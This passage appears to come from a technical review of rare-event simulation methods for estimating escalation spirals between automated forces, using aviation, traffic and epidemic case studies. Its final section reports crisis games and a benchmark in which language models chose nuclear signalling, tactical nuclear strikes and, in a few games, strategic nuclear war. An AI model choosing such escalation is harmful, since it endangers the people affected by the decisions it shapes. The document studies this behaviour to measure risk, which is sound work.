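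Miller, Corcoran and Schneider (2021), in *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo*, fit several bell curves at once. They weight every sample using the mixture of all the curves, so samples far from the other curves get more weight, which tends to push the curves apart. Helal and Elvira (2025) keep this weighting but fit the curves differently. They select the top share of each curve's samples separately, so that one productive curve cannot crowd out the rest, and then assign each selected sample to the curve most likely to have produced it. If a few weights dominate, they flatten the weights before refitting the curves.

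Their clearest test has two inputs and four separate failure regions, with a total probability of 6.4 in 100,000. With four curves, the 2021 method found two regions and the 2025 method found all four. At 200 samples per curve and stage, the typical error was 453% of the true probability for the older method and 4.5% for the newer one. The comparison puts the older method at some disadvantage, because Miller and colleagues had used 25 curves on a less rare version of the same problem and reported a typical error of 2.3%. The newer method also needs enough curves. When it had fewer than four in this test, the curves settled on the most probable failures. An analyst studying escalation doesn't know how many routes there are, and so doesn't know how many curves are enough.

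Helal and Elvira also reuse the learning batches in the final estimate, giving the most recent ones the most influence. In the four-region test, this lowered the error only from 4.5% to 4.4%, which hardly justifies giving up a fresh final batch.

### Many inputs

Each refit uses likelihood ratios, which degenerate as the number of altered inputs grows. Chan and Kroese show this with independent yes-or-no inputs, each "yes" with probability 0.1. The rare event is that at least 60% are "yes", and the best proposal raises each probability to about 0.6. With 50 inputs, the staged method mostly fitted values between 0.56 and 0.66, which worked well. With 80 inputs, the fitted values varied so widely that the variance of the final estimate was over 100 times that of their improved method.

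Kroese and colleagues give typical results for the 80-input problem, where the true probability is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. The staged method gave 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 30%, so the true value was nearly six reported standard errors away.

The family contained a good proposal, but the staged fitting did not produce it. Chan and Kroese skip the stages and sample from q* directly by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which can draw from a distribution without knowing its normalizing constant. The method starts from one run in which the event happens, then repeatedly redraws one input at a time from that input's original distribution, subject to the condition that the event still happens. The resulting runs are a sample from q*, so the analyst can fit the proposal to them in a single step without weights. A few hundred to a thousand such runs are usually enough for the fit. The final estimate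 still comes from a separate batch of independent, weighted runs.

Their main application is a loan portfolio in which a shared shock can make many borrowers default together, much as a common cause can make many agents escalate at once. With 1,000 borrowers, they estimated a probability of 2.28 in a billion to within about 1% from 50,000 final samples. They altered only five parameters, because the shared variables largely determine whether a large loss occurs.

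The remedy is harder to apply to an engagement simulation. It has to start from a spiral, though an adaptive stress test might supply one. For the loans, simple formulas give the values of each input that keep the loss above the threshold. A simulator would usually have to rerun the exchange after every change to check whether it still produced a spiral. Changing an early sensor reading may also alter everything after it, so most changes could turn the spiral into an ordinary encounter. Successive runs also resemble one another, and a chain that starts on one route to a spiral may never reach another.

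Helal and Elvira instead handle high-dimensional problems by stabilising the estimated shape of each bell curve. In a test with 80 inputs and a true probability of 2.33 in 10,000, their method estimated 2.13 in 10,000, while the 2021 method estimated 4.83 in 10,000. This is good progress, but all their tests use simple formulas with bell-curve inputs, and none of the probabilities is below 6 in 100,000.

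### Aircraft and cars

Jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, by Katz and colleagues' figures, and fly more than 75 million hours a year. *Improving Aircraft Collision Risk Estimation using the Cross-Entropy Method* (Kim and Kochenderfer, 2015) used the method to estimate how often collision avoidance systems fail, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). According to the survey, the proposal distributions came from a family that can be refitted with an explicit formula.

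O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tried a much larger problem in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated six vehicles on two kilometres of a Californian motorway. One was the automated car under test, which they treated as a black box. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the other five. They scored each run by its smallest time to collision. The method could alter the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 weights in the drivers' network. To keep the likelihood ratios manageable, they let the average of each weight move by at most 0.01.

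They first tested a car that steered by laser range-finder, with 100 learning batches of 5,000 runs, a top share of 1% and a smoothing step of 0.8. These are their estimates, with standard errors, of the number of dangerous runs per million:

| Method | Runs in the estimate | Time to collision below 0.14 s | Below 0.20 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Monte Carlo | 1.3 million | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
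| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Naive Monte Carlo | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 | 1,850 ± 136 |

For the rarer event, the cross-entropy estimate is more precise than the naive one from the same number of runs, but this comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used for learning. Naive Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 5 per million, lower than the 8.9 in the table. The method did better on a second car, which steered mainly by camera and was about 15 times slower to simulate. For that car, 20 batches of 1,000 runs were enough for learning, and the proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as naive sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues put the overall gain at between 2 and 20 times. That is far below the ladder's factor of tens of thousands, partly because their events were less rare and they restricted the proposal so tightly.

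The cross-entropy estimate was below the best naive estimate at seven of the eight thresholds compared across the two cars. This may be chance, because the estimates at different thresholds share the same runs and most of the differences are within the margin of error. But we would also expect this pattern if the proposal had neglected some kinds of crash.

The learned proposal made the other cars box in the test car and raised the speed of those behind it by 20%. It also produced many sideswipes, because the score measured distance from the centre of the test car, which is smaller for a car alongside than for one in front or behind. The same could happen with escalation. If the score counts launches, the method will favour exchanges with many minor launches and may learn little about those in which a few strikes on command posts cause the damage.

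## Multilevel splitting: copying the runs that come closest

Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method make spirals common by changing the simulation's probabilities, but multilevel splitting works without changing them. The analyst sets intermediate stages between an ordinary encounter and a spiral, copies the runs that reach each stage, and continues every copy with new random numbers. A full spiral almost never happens in a single run, but each step from one stage to the next happens fairly often. Blom, Bakker and Krystul, who applied the idea to air traffic, write that physicists used it early on to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield.

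### The procedure

The analyst first chooses a score function, which here has to be computable at any moment of a run, and then a rising series of scores to serve as levels. The last level is the spiral itself. A run can't reach a level without reaching all the lower ones, so

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

where pₖ is the probability that a run reaches level k, given that it has reached level k − 1. The procedure estimates these probabilities one at a time:

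1. Start N runs in the ordinary way.
2. Continue each run until it reaches the next level or ends.
3. Record the share of runs that reached the level, and save the full state of each at that moment.
4. Copy the saved states until there are N of them again.
5. Give every copy fresh random numbers and return to step 2, until the runs have attempted the last level.
6. Multiply the recorded shares.

If no run reaches a given level, the study stops there and the estimate is zero. When a large salvo carries a run past several levels at once, the run counts as having reached each of them.

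The simplest way to copy is to pick N times at random from the saved states, but this can drop some successful runs by chance. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that keeps them all. If 30 of 100 runs succeed, the method copies each one three times and picks the remaining ten at random from the 30, without picking any twice.

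On the ladder, let every rung from 2 to 20 be a level. An exchange that has just arrived at rung k will either reach rung k + 1 or fall all the way to rung 0. The gambler's ruin formula gives the probability that it reaches rung k + 1:

pₖ = (rᵏ − 1)/(rᵏ⁺¹ − 1), where r = 7/3.

This probability is 0.30 from rung 1, 0.38 from rung 2 and 0.41 from rung 3, and it is soon very close to 3/7, or about 0.43. When we multiply the 19 probabilities, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving the exact answer of 5.83 in 100 million.

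All runs that arrive at a rung are in the same state, so the 19 shares are independent and their squared relative errors add up:

relative error ≈ √(Σ (1 − pₖ)/(N pₖ)).

The sum of (1 − pₖ)/pₖ is 26.8, so 1,000 starts per level give a relative error of about 16%. The whole study takes 19,000 short segments, or about 252,000 moves. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 640 million runs and 1.6 billion moves for the same precision. Importance sampling with swapped probabilities would need only 28 runs and about 730 moves on the ladder, but the analyst would have to know which probabilities to swap, which splitting doesn't require.

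The spacing of the levels matters. The studies below all use 19,000 segments:

| Levels | Starts per level | Relative error | Moves simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every rung from 2 to 20 | 1,000 | 16% | 252,000 |
| Rungs 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 | 3,800 | 19% | 370,000 |
| Rungs 10 and 20 | 9,500 | about 100% | 261,000 |
| Rung 20 only (naive Monte Carlo) | 19,000 | about 3,000% | 47,500 |

With levels only at rungs 10 and 20, each step succeeds two or three times in 10,000, so both steps are still rare events. Five levels do almost as well as 19 and might be the better choice in an engagement simulation, where saving and restoring states takes time.

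### When the estimate is unbiased

In most simulations the shares are not independent, because the runs that succeed at one level supply the starting states for the next. Blom and colleagues warn that a product of dependent estimates can, in general, be heavily biased. They credit Garvels and colleagues with first showing that splitting avoids this bias for discrete-time Markov processes, whose future depends only on their present state.

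We can see why by giving the first N runs a total weight of 1. A run that ends early loses its weight, and a successful run passes its weight on to its copies. Copying therefore adds no weight on average, and the expected weight that reaches the top is P. For a version of splitting in which every run carries an explicit weight, Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, prove that the estimate is unbiased if and only if the weights of a run's copies, as fractions of that run's own weight, add up to 1 on average.

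This argument fails if the saved state omits something that affects the future, such as a controller's memory. It also fails if the analyst discards studies in which no run survives. Blom and colleagues record those studies as zero, but *On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis* (Clémençon, Cousien and colleagues, 2013) describes an algorithm that stops and restarts in that case. Restarting and keeping only the studies that finish makes the average too high. On the ladder with levels at rungs 10 and 20, about 20% of studies give zero, and leaving them out raises the average estimate by about 25%.

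Fixed levels require the analyst to know roughly where to put them. Clémençon and colleagues describe an adaptive version that sets the levels during the simulation. It sorts the runs by their highest score and makes the k-th best score the next level. The program then keeps the k best runs and replaces the others with copies of them. This gives each step about the same probability, which is what the analyst wants.

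Ties can badly distort the adaptive version's estimate, and they are common when the score is a count. Suppose an analyst applies this version to the ladder and keeps the top 5% of a large batch. About 11.4% of the runs reach rung 3 and 4.7% reach rung 4, so the first level is set at rung 3. If the software records the share reaching that level as 5% instead of 11.4%, the first factor is less than half what it should be. The same mistake occurs at the next levels, which fall at rungs 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. The final estimate is about 2.9 in a billion, which is 20 times too low. Recording the share of runs that actually reached each level removes the error.

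*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* proves that adaptive versions that handle such details correctly are unbiased for any score function and any number of runs. An analyst who doesn't want to check whether a program qualifies can choose the levels with an adaptive pilot study, then keep them fixed for a new set of runs.

### Copies that cannot diverge

Splitting gains its precision from copies that develop differently after they are made. Suppose a ladder simulator draws all of a run's moves at the start and stores the list in the saved state. Every copy then repeats its parent's moves. A study with 1,000 starts contains only 1,000 different exchanges, however many copies the analyst makes, and the product of the shares is close to the naive estimate from 1,000 runs. The exchange that escalates furthest typically reaches only rung 8 or 9, so the estimate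 is almost always zero.

Engagement simulations can have the same problem in a milder form, as when all the copies of a run share the same dud missiles. The analyst can fix this by redrawing any hidden quantity that hasn't yet influenced the run. Zaker and colleagues do this with a hidden countdown that determines when one simulated car reacts to the other, drawing a new countdown whenever a run resumes. This is correct because the countdown is exponential, so the part already used up doesn't affect the part that remains. The reaction delay is not exponential, so the model makes the speed of the countdown depend on how long the car has already waited. If an analyst redraws a delay directly, the new value has to agree with what has happened so far. For example, if a message takes between 0 and 10 seconds, with all delays equally likely, and hasn't arrived after 6 seconds, the remaining delay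 should be a random number between 0 and 4 seconds.

Copies of deterministic software can still diverge if their inputs are noisy. A missile controller, for example, will react differently to different radar errors. Copies of a language model that samples its words at random will also diverge, because they will write different continuations.

Even when copies diverge properly, many of the spirals at the end of a study share ancestors. On the ladder with random copying and 1,000 starts per level, about 430 runs reach rung 20 at the last level, and on average they descend from only about 40 of the 300 runs that first climbed to rung 2. This is harmless on the ladder, because a run's future depends only on its current rung. In an engagement simulation, all the descendants of one run share its weather, starting positions and first detections, so 430 spirals from 40 ancestors provide much less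 evidence about those conditions than 430 independent spirals would. Analysts can check for this by counting the ancestors and repeating the whole study several times.

### The ideal score function

The best possible score for a state is the probability that it leads to a spiral. On the ladder this probability is h(i), which rises with every rung, so scoring by rung selects the same runs as scoring by h. If states with equal scores are equally likely to become spirals, it doesn't matter which of them the program copies, but if their chances differ widely, the result depends on whether the program happens to copy the few dangerous ones.

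With fixed levels, the estimate is unbiased even if the score function is poor. But a poor score function makes the estimate vary widely from study to study. Most studies underestimate the probability and an occasional one greatly overestimates it, so an analyst who runs only one will probably get an underestimate.

A count of shots is the obvious score for an engagement, and it can be badly wrong. One reason is that it ignores the time left. Take the ladder with the 30-move window, in which only spirals that finish before people can intervene count. The same rung then carries very different risks at different times:

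| Move on which the exchange reaches rung 10 | Moves left | Chance of reaching rung 20 in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 21 | 1 in 10,800 |
| 19 | 11 | 1 in 169,000 |
| 21 | 9 | zero |

About a third of the exchanges that reach rung 10 get there too late to reach rung 20 within the window. A program that scores by rung copies them just as it copies the others, and all the computation spent on those copies is wasted. If the event is a long exchange, the analyst can define the levels by time. Clémençon and colleagues describe this for the persistence of an epidemic, where a run reaches the next level if the disease is still present at the next date.

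A score can be even more misleading when controllers have alert states. Suppose both controllers raise with probability 0.3 normally and 0.6 on alert, and that each stays in its current state. An exchange at rung 3 between two alerted controllers has a 70% chance of reaching rung 20. An exchange at rung 12 between two normal ones has a chance of about 1 in 880. The first is about 600 times more likely to get there, but a score that only counts rungs would rank it far below the second. The score should increase sharply when a controller enters the alert state, and that state should probably have its own level.

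Each side's beliefs about the other can affect how close a run is to an exchange, even before anyone has fired. A controller might keep a running estimate of the probability that it is under attack and open fire when the estimate passes 0.9. In one run it has seen six shots and attributed them to an announced exercise, so its estimate is 0.2. In another it has seen no shots, but a fire-control radar has locked on to it and its estimate is 0.85. The second run is much closer to an exchange. A score function can use both controllers' internal estimates, even though neither side could see the other's in reality, because the score only determines which runs to copy. If a controller's internals can't be inspected, the analyst can restart it from the saved state a few dozen times and count how often it fires in the next few seconds.

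The score also has to reflect the whole definition of a spiral. The example definition required at least 50 launches within 60 seconds and a chain of at least six responses between the sides. A run with 45 launches from one planned strike should score well below 90%, because its chain is too short. One reasonable score is the smaller of two fractions, launches divided by 50 and chain length divided by six, which is high only when both conditions are close to being met. The analyst can leave the counterfactual replays until the end, then replay the runs that pass the last level and multiply the estimate by the share that still qualify.

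A rough model can supply a first score. An analyst who has measured the controllers' response rates could use the branching process to calculate the probability of a spiral from each number of unanswered acts, then adjust that probability for alert states and remaining ammunition. The score only has to put the states in roughly the right order, because the detailed simulation still determines the shares.

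### How fast a score may rise

Dean and Dupuis study a version of splitting that does not fix the number of runs per level. Each run that reaches a level splits into several copies, regardless of what happens to the others, so the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of levels. They call this instability and consider it more troubling than the method's other weakness, high variance. They think high variance is less dangerous in splitting than in importance sampling because the weights can never exceed 1.

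They consider a family of problems in which the event becomes exponentially rarer, and they assign every state a number that measures how unlikely the event is from there. They mainly show that the number of runs stays manageable if and only if the score function, once scaled, is a subsolution of the equation that this measure satisfies. Roughly, the scaled score can't change faster along any path than the path's improbability allows. To scale the score, they multiply it by the logarithm of the average number of copies and divide it by the distance between levels.

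On the ladder the condition is simple. For high rungs, climbing one more rung makes a run 7/3 times rarer, so the program can afford an average of up to 7/3 copies at each rung. The table gives the average number of runs that reach the top for each initial run, on the usual ladder and on one with twice as many rungs:

| Copies at each rung | Spirals per start, 20 rungs | Spirals per start, 40 rungs |
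| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0007 |
| 7/3 on average | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 23 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 190 million |

To get 7/3 copies on average, the program makes two copies two-thirds of the time and three copies one-third of the time, each with 3/7 of the parent's weight. Making only two copies is inefficient because the runs tend to die out before they reach the top, but it doesn't overload the computer. With four copies, a single start on the longer ladder could never finish.

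The condition also explains why the number of shots is a poor score. Suppose a battery always answers a detection with a salvo of ten missiles, and the analyst puts a level at every launch. The first detection then takes the run through ten levels, though nothing improbable has happened. If the program splits each run in two at every level, it ends up with 1,024 copies of a run that is hardly any closer to a spiral. Fixing the number of runs per level prevents this growth, but those ten levels would still accomplish nothing.

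An analyst can satisfy the condition without knowing the exact probability of a spiral. Dean and Dupuis point out that subsolutions can be much easier to construct than the true solution, and that their value at the starting state determines how quickly the variance shrinks as the event gets rarer. The best value is the true solution's value at that state. A lower value makes the method less efficient but keeps it stable, so it is safer to start with too few copies than with too many. Splitting also works with a wider class of subsolutions than importance sampling does.

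The theory assumes a known mathematical description of how unlikely each path is, which nobody has for two opposing weapon systems. The analyst can instead run a pilot study and count the live runs at each level. If the count grows steadily from level to level, the score is rising too fast or the program is making too many copies.

### Timers and backward search

Some rare events depend on the order in which things happen, even when every component behaves normally. Suppose side A's battery fires unless a recall message arrives within five seconds, while side B stands down if it detects no launch within eight seconds. Whether the exchange continues depends on which timer runs out first. A score based only on recorded acts is the same for a run whose recall message is about to arrive and one whose message will arrive too late.

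In *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025) address this problem in reliability engineering. They observe that existing methods fail for a potentially large class of models in which an unusual combination of timer values causes the rare event. A typical case is a system that breaks down only if its parts fail in a particular order. The program can't use the list of failed parts to measure how close such a system is to breaking down.

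Their method works backwards from the event. It starts with the states in which the event has happened, finds the states that could lead there in one step, and repeats. For each state, it also finds the range of timer values from which the event is still possible. This search uses only the shortest and longest times each timer can take, not their probabilities. The splitting procedure has to change only in how it scores runs, using the search results for each run's current state and timer values. It can then give a score of zero to a run that can no longer reach the event in time.

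This approach requires a larger calculation before the simulation starts, because the program has to distinguish many more states. The work of storing and updating the timer limits for one state grows only polynomially with the number of timers, but the number of states can still be large. Dengler and colleagues present a prototype and describe their experiments as preliminary.

The method also requires a model written as states, transitions and timers. An analyst could write a rule-based missile controller that way, but not a neural network or a detailed flight simulation. A cruder version would work for almost any engagement. At each level, the program calculates the most launches both sides could still make before the window closes, given their ammunition and maximum firing rates. If that isn't enough to reach the threshold, the program can stop the run, because it can't become a spiral.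 On the ladder with a 30-move window, this rule would remove the third of exchanges that arrive at rung 10 too late.

### Epidemics

An epidemic resembles an escalating exchange because each infection causes more infections. The average number of new cases caused by one case corresponds to the loop gain, and the number of people who can still catch the disease falls much as magazines run down. Clémençon and colleagues applied splitting to several epidemic models, from textbook examples to a model of HIV in Cuba fitted to real data.

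In their simplest example, a disease spreads in generations, and the task is to estimate the probability that at least 90 people catch it within ten generations. Naive Monte Carlo put this at 14.4 in 1,000. They ran splitting with several settings, keeping 50%, 80% or 95% of the runs at each step. All four settings that kept half the runs gave about 1 in 1,000, roughly 14 times too low. The standard deviation of those estimates was less than 0.3 in 1,000, so repeating the study would have given similar wrong answers that looked precise. Keeping 95% gave estimates between 14.0 and 14.2 in 1,000, with almost as much scatter as naive Monte Carlo. Clémençon and colleagues blame the poor results on selecting too strictly over a fixed number of steps.

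In the continuous-time models, keeping a smaller share of the runs at each step worked best, the opposite of the earlier result. For a smallpox outbreak in a community of 120 people in Abakaliki, Nigeria, the naive estimate, which served as the benchmark, was 2.5 in 1,000. Splitting gave 2.7 when it kept 1% of the runs at each step, 2.9 when it kept 5%, and 3.6 when it kept 20%. The cross-entropy method gave 1.6, again far from the benchmark despite a small standard deviation. It also had numerical problems with the likelihood ratios, and the team stopped using it for larger populations.

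The Cuban model has a feature that armed forces share. Each diagnosed person helps the health service trace others, and this effect fades with time, so the rate of new diagnoses depends on how recently earlier ones occurred. The event is that the total number of diagnoses passes a threshold. The figures below are probabilities per 10,000 epidemics, with the standard deviation of a single estimate. Each naive estimate comes from 1,000 simulated epidemics, and each splitting estimate starts with 1,000:

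| Threshold | Naive Monte Carlo | Splitting, keeping 1% | Naive estimates equal to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,500 | 34 ± 18 | 35 ± 17 | 2.4% |
| 8,800 | 1.7 ± 4.0 | 1.5 ± 3.0 | 84.4% |
| 9,000 | 0.14 ± 1.2 | 0.043 ± 0.44 | 98.6% |

Clémençon and colleagues call the approach "quite promising", which is a stronger conclusion than their figures support. At the highest threshold, the standard deviation of the splitting estimate is ten times the estimate, which is no better in relative terms than naive Monte Carlo. A step that keeps only 1% of the runs leaves about ten out of 1,000, so chance strongly affects every later level. Splitting does much better on the ladder because the levels are close together and the current rung contains everything that matters for what happens next.

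Epidemics match the self-feeding part of a spiral better than any of the traffic examples, but they are a poor match for the decisions that drive it. Unlike a virus, an automated force can estimate its opponent's intentions and hold fire. In a simple epidemic model, the program can score a run well using little more than the current number of infected people, but good results there wouldn't justify scoring an escalation run by the number of shots fired.

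### Two cars changing lanes

Zaker and colleagues simulated two automated cars on a three-lane road. The cars start in the left and right lanes, both travelling at 20 metres per second, and decide at the same moment to move into a gap in the middle lane. One car can detect the other's position and intention once the two are close enough. After a short reaction delay, it calculates the time to collision and returns to its own lane if this is 10 seconds or less. The other car cannot do this and continues its lane change.

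The score is distance. Each car has six nested ellipses around it, and a run reaches a level when the two cars' ellipses of the same size touch. The outermost are twice as long and wide as the innermost, which fit tightly around the cars and represent a collision. Each study used 100 runs per level, and the published figures are averages of 100 studies. The team varied the size of the area within which the first car becomes aware of the second:

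| Relative size of the awareness area | Splitting, collisions per million | Naive Monte Carlo, collisions per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5825 | 191 | 180 |
| 1.6275 | 86 | 79 |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 0.54 | 0 |

The two methods agree well in the first two rows, and splitting still gives usable estimates for probabilities as low as 5.4 in 10 million. The results also show that the probability of a rare event can be very sensitive to a design choice, since making the awareness area about 10% longer and wider reduced the estimated probability of collision by a factor of about 350.

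The evidence for the smallest figures is weaker than it appears. Zaker and colleagues give no standard errors and don't state how many naive runs they made. Both non-zero naive results are whole numbers of collisions per million, which suggests a million runs or more. If the splitting estimate in the third row were right, a million naive runs should have produced seven or eight collisions, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 2,000. Either the naive sample was smaller there or the splitting estimate is too high, and readers can't tell which without standard errors.

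The scenario has two automated agents with conflicting plans, but it lacks the feedback loop of an escalation spiral because only one car reacts to the other, and it does so to reduce the danger. Distance works as a score here because the cars collide when the distance between them reaches zero. Two hostile forces are closer to a harder case, in which both cars can respond. Each car might then return to its own lane and try again, or wait for the other, so the score would need to include what each expected the other to do.

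### Aircraft that keep themselves apart

The aviation study used the most detailed simulator of the three. It examined "free flight", a proposed system in which aircraft choose their own routes and keep themselves apart without instructions from ground controllers. Even with two aircraft, the simulation had about 10²⁵ possible combinations of operating modes, such as whether each piece of equipment was working.

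In the 2007 paper by Blom and colleagues, two aircraft start about 250 kilometres apart at the same height and fly directly towards each other at 240 metres per second. They would collide after a little over 500 seconds if neither turned. The team set eight levels. The shares below come from the first of ten studies with an improved version of splitting:

| Level | What the two aircraft have reached | Share of runs |
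| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Predicted to come too close within 8 minutes | 0.993 |
| 2 | Predicted to come too close within 2.5 minutes | 0.295 |
| 3 | Predicted to come too close within 1.5 minutes | 0.040 |
| 4 | Within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet | 0.00027 |
| 5 | Within 2.5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet | 0.206 |
| 6 | Within 1.25 nautical miles and 500 feet | 0.427 |
| 7 | Within 0.5 nautical miles and 250 feet | 0.855 |
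| 8 | Within about 100 metres and 131 feet (a collision) | 0.810 |

For the first three levels, "too close" means within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The product of the shares is 1.93 in 10 million. Over all ten studies the average was 1.9 in 10 million, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in 10 million. The individual shares varied much more than the product. In the first four studies, for example, the level 5 share ranged from 0.118 to 0.233, while the final estimates stayed between 1.76 and 1.96 in 10 million. Treating the shares as independent would have greatly overestimated the error.

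Ordinary splitting typically found no runs that reached level 4, so its estimate was zero. This happened because 98.4% of the risk came from encounters in which the shared communication system had failed. When communications worked, the aircraft nearly always avoided each other, and copying the runs that came closest mostly produced more runs in which they did so. The improved version kept a separate group of 5,000 runs for each of the four combinations of working and failed systems. When the team made the relevant equipment 100 times more reliable, the estimated probability of collision fell by a factor of 100, as it should if equipment failures cause nearly all the risk.

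This is the alert-state problem in a real application. Distance was a sensible score for most of the simulation, but it couldn't distinguish a pair of aircraft that had lost contact from a pair that would soon turn away. In an engagement simulation, the number of launches could likewise fail to reflect a jammed data link. Ordinary splitting had worked in the team's earlier studies of the same simulator, where the risk came mostly from gradual random movement, so success in one scenario doesn't guarantee success in another.

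The two aircraft observe each other and react automatically, as two opposing forces would, but they work toward the same outcome. The danger in this scenario arises when they stop interacting, whereas an escalation spiral arises from the interaction between the forces.

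## Estimating rare escalation when the decision-makers are language models

An automated force could also use a large language model to make its decisions or advise on them. Such a model is a program that writes text piece by piece by drawing from learned probabilities. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models are entering defence and national-security work. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the models may still shape the options those humans see. Researchers have run many crisis games with language models, mostly to study how the models behave rather than to estimate small probabilities.

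### What crisis games have found

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides chose at the same moment from 30 options. The options ran from complete surrender, scored −95, through all-out conventional war (100) and a tactical nuclear strike (450) to strategic nuclear war (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played a copy of itself, and crossed the main thresholds this often:

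| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

At least one side passed 450 in 95% of games and 850 in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options below zero, which involve concessions or withdrawal.

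GPT-5.2 reached 1,000, strategic nuclear war, in two games, both times by accident. It chose 950, a final warning, in one and 725, an expanded nuclear campaign, in the other. The game's accident rule, which sometimes moves a nuclear-level choice up by one to three rungs, raised both to 1,000. The probability of an accident is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model has rated the risk of miscalculation. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of 1,000. The number of games that reach 1,000 therefore depends partly on a setting that Payne picked, and an analyst estimating the probability of reaching it would have to decide beforehand whether to count accidents.

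The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 passed 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. The rules also favour escalation, because the side with the more escalatory action gains territory and a large enough lead wins the game. In one scenario, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. These choices make the games useful for comparing models under pressure, but the 95% is a poor guide to how the same models would act in a crisis where escalation gained them nothing.

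Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested single decisions instead. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. No model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

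Repeated decisions explain part of the gap between 1.9% and 95%. Payne's games average about 31 decisions each, and if each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap could come from the different models and scenarios, from the rules, or from each side reacting to the other. Only the last is a feedback loop, and the benchmark can't measure its loop gain because it has no opponent that replies.

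A single decision can depend a lot on chance. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some of that disagreement may come from the order of the options, which Jensen and colleagues shuffled every time, but an analyst who asks a model once and records the answer as its policy will often be wrong.

Both studies follow an earlier one, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). In its games, eight nations, all run by the same model, chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 27. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

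### When ordinary games are enough

If most games escalate, naive Monte Carlo is enough. The table shows how many games it needs for a relative error of 10%, assuming that a game takes about 37,000 words, Payne's average.

| Share of games with the event | Games needed | Words generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 6 | 220,000 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 71 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3.7 billion |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3.7 trillion |

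Rare-event methods become worthwhile somewhere around the third row. Events that rare could include a deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war, or any nuclear use by a model that seldom escalates. Payne's games are too few to establish whether Claude Sonnet 4 belongs in that row for strategic war, because choosing it in none of 14 appearances is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

### A run made of words

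A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each depending on all the tokens before it. A run of a 37,000-word crisis game therefore involves perhaps 50,000 random draws, plus any the game's rules add.

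The temperature setting controls how random the model's choices are. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of zero the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, and the only remaining randomness comes from the game's rules and the choice of scenario. Anyone reporting an estimate of P has to state the temperature, just as they state the opponent's policy.

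Weight degeneracy is a serious risk with so many draws, since most tokens have little to do with escalation. Even if each token multiplies the second moment of the importance weights by only 1.001, 50,000 tokens multiply it by about 5 × 10²¹. Computing the importance weights also requires the probability of every token. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable parameters can obtain these probabilities, but a company that sells access to a closed model may return only the text and may hide part of the model's reasoning.

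Runs are easier to save when the decision-makers are language models than in most engagement simulations, which have to store details such as fuel levels and radar tracks. If each request to a model contains all the information it should use, the text so far is the model's complete state, and copying the text copies the run. This makes methods that copy runs attractive, especially for closed models.

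### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted such a method from molecular simulation, where Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to study how proteins bind. It resembles multilevel splitting, but it redistributes the runs at set times instead of waiting for each to reach a level, and it keeps some of the unpromising runs. For a fixed prompt, it works as follows:

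1. Start N empty texts, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Extend every text to the next checkpoint by sampling from the unaltered model. The weights stay the same.
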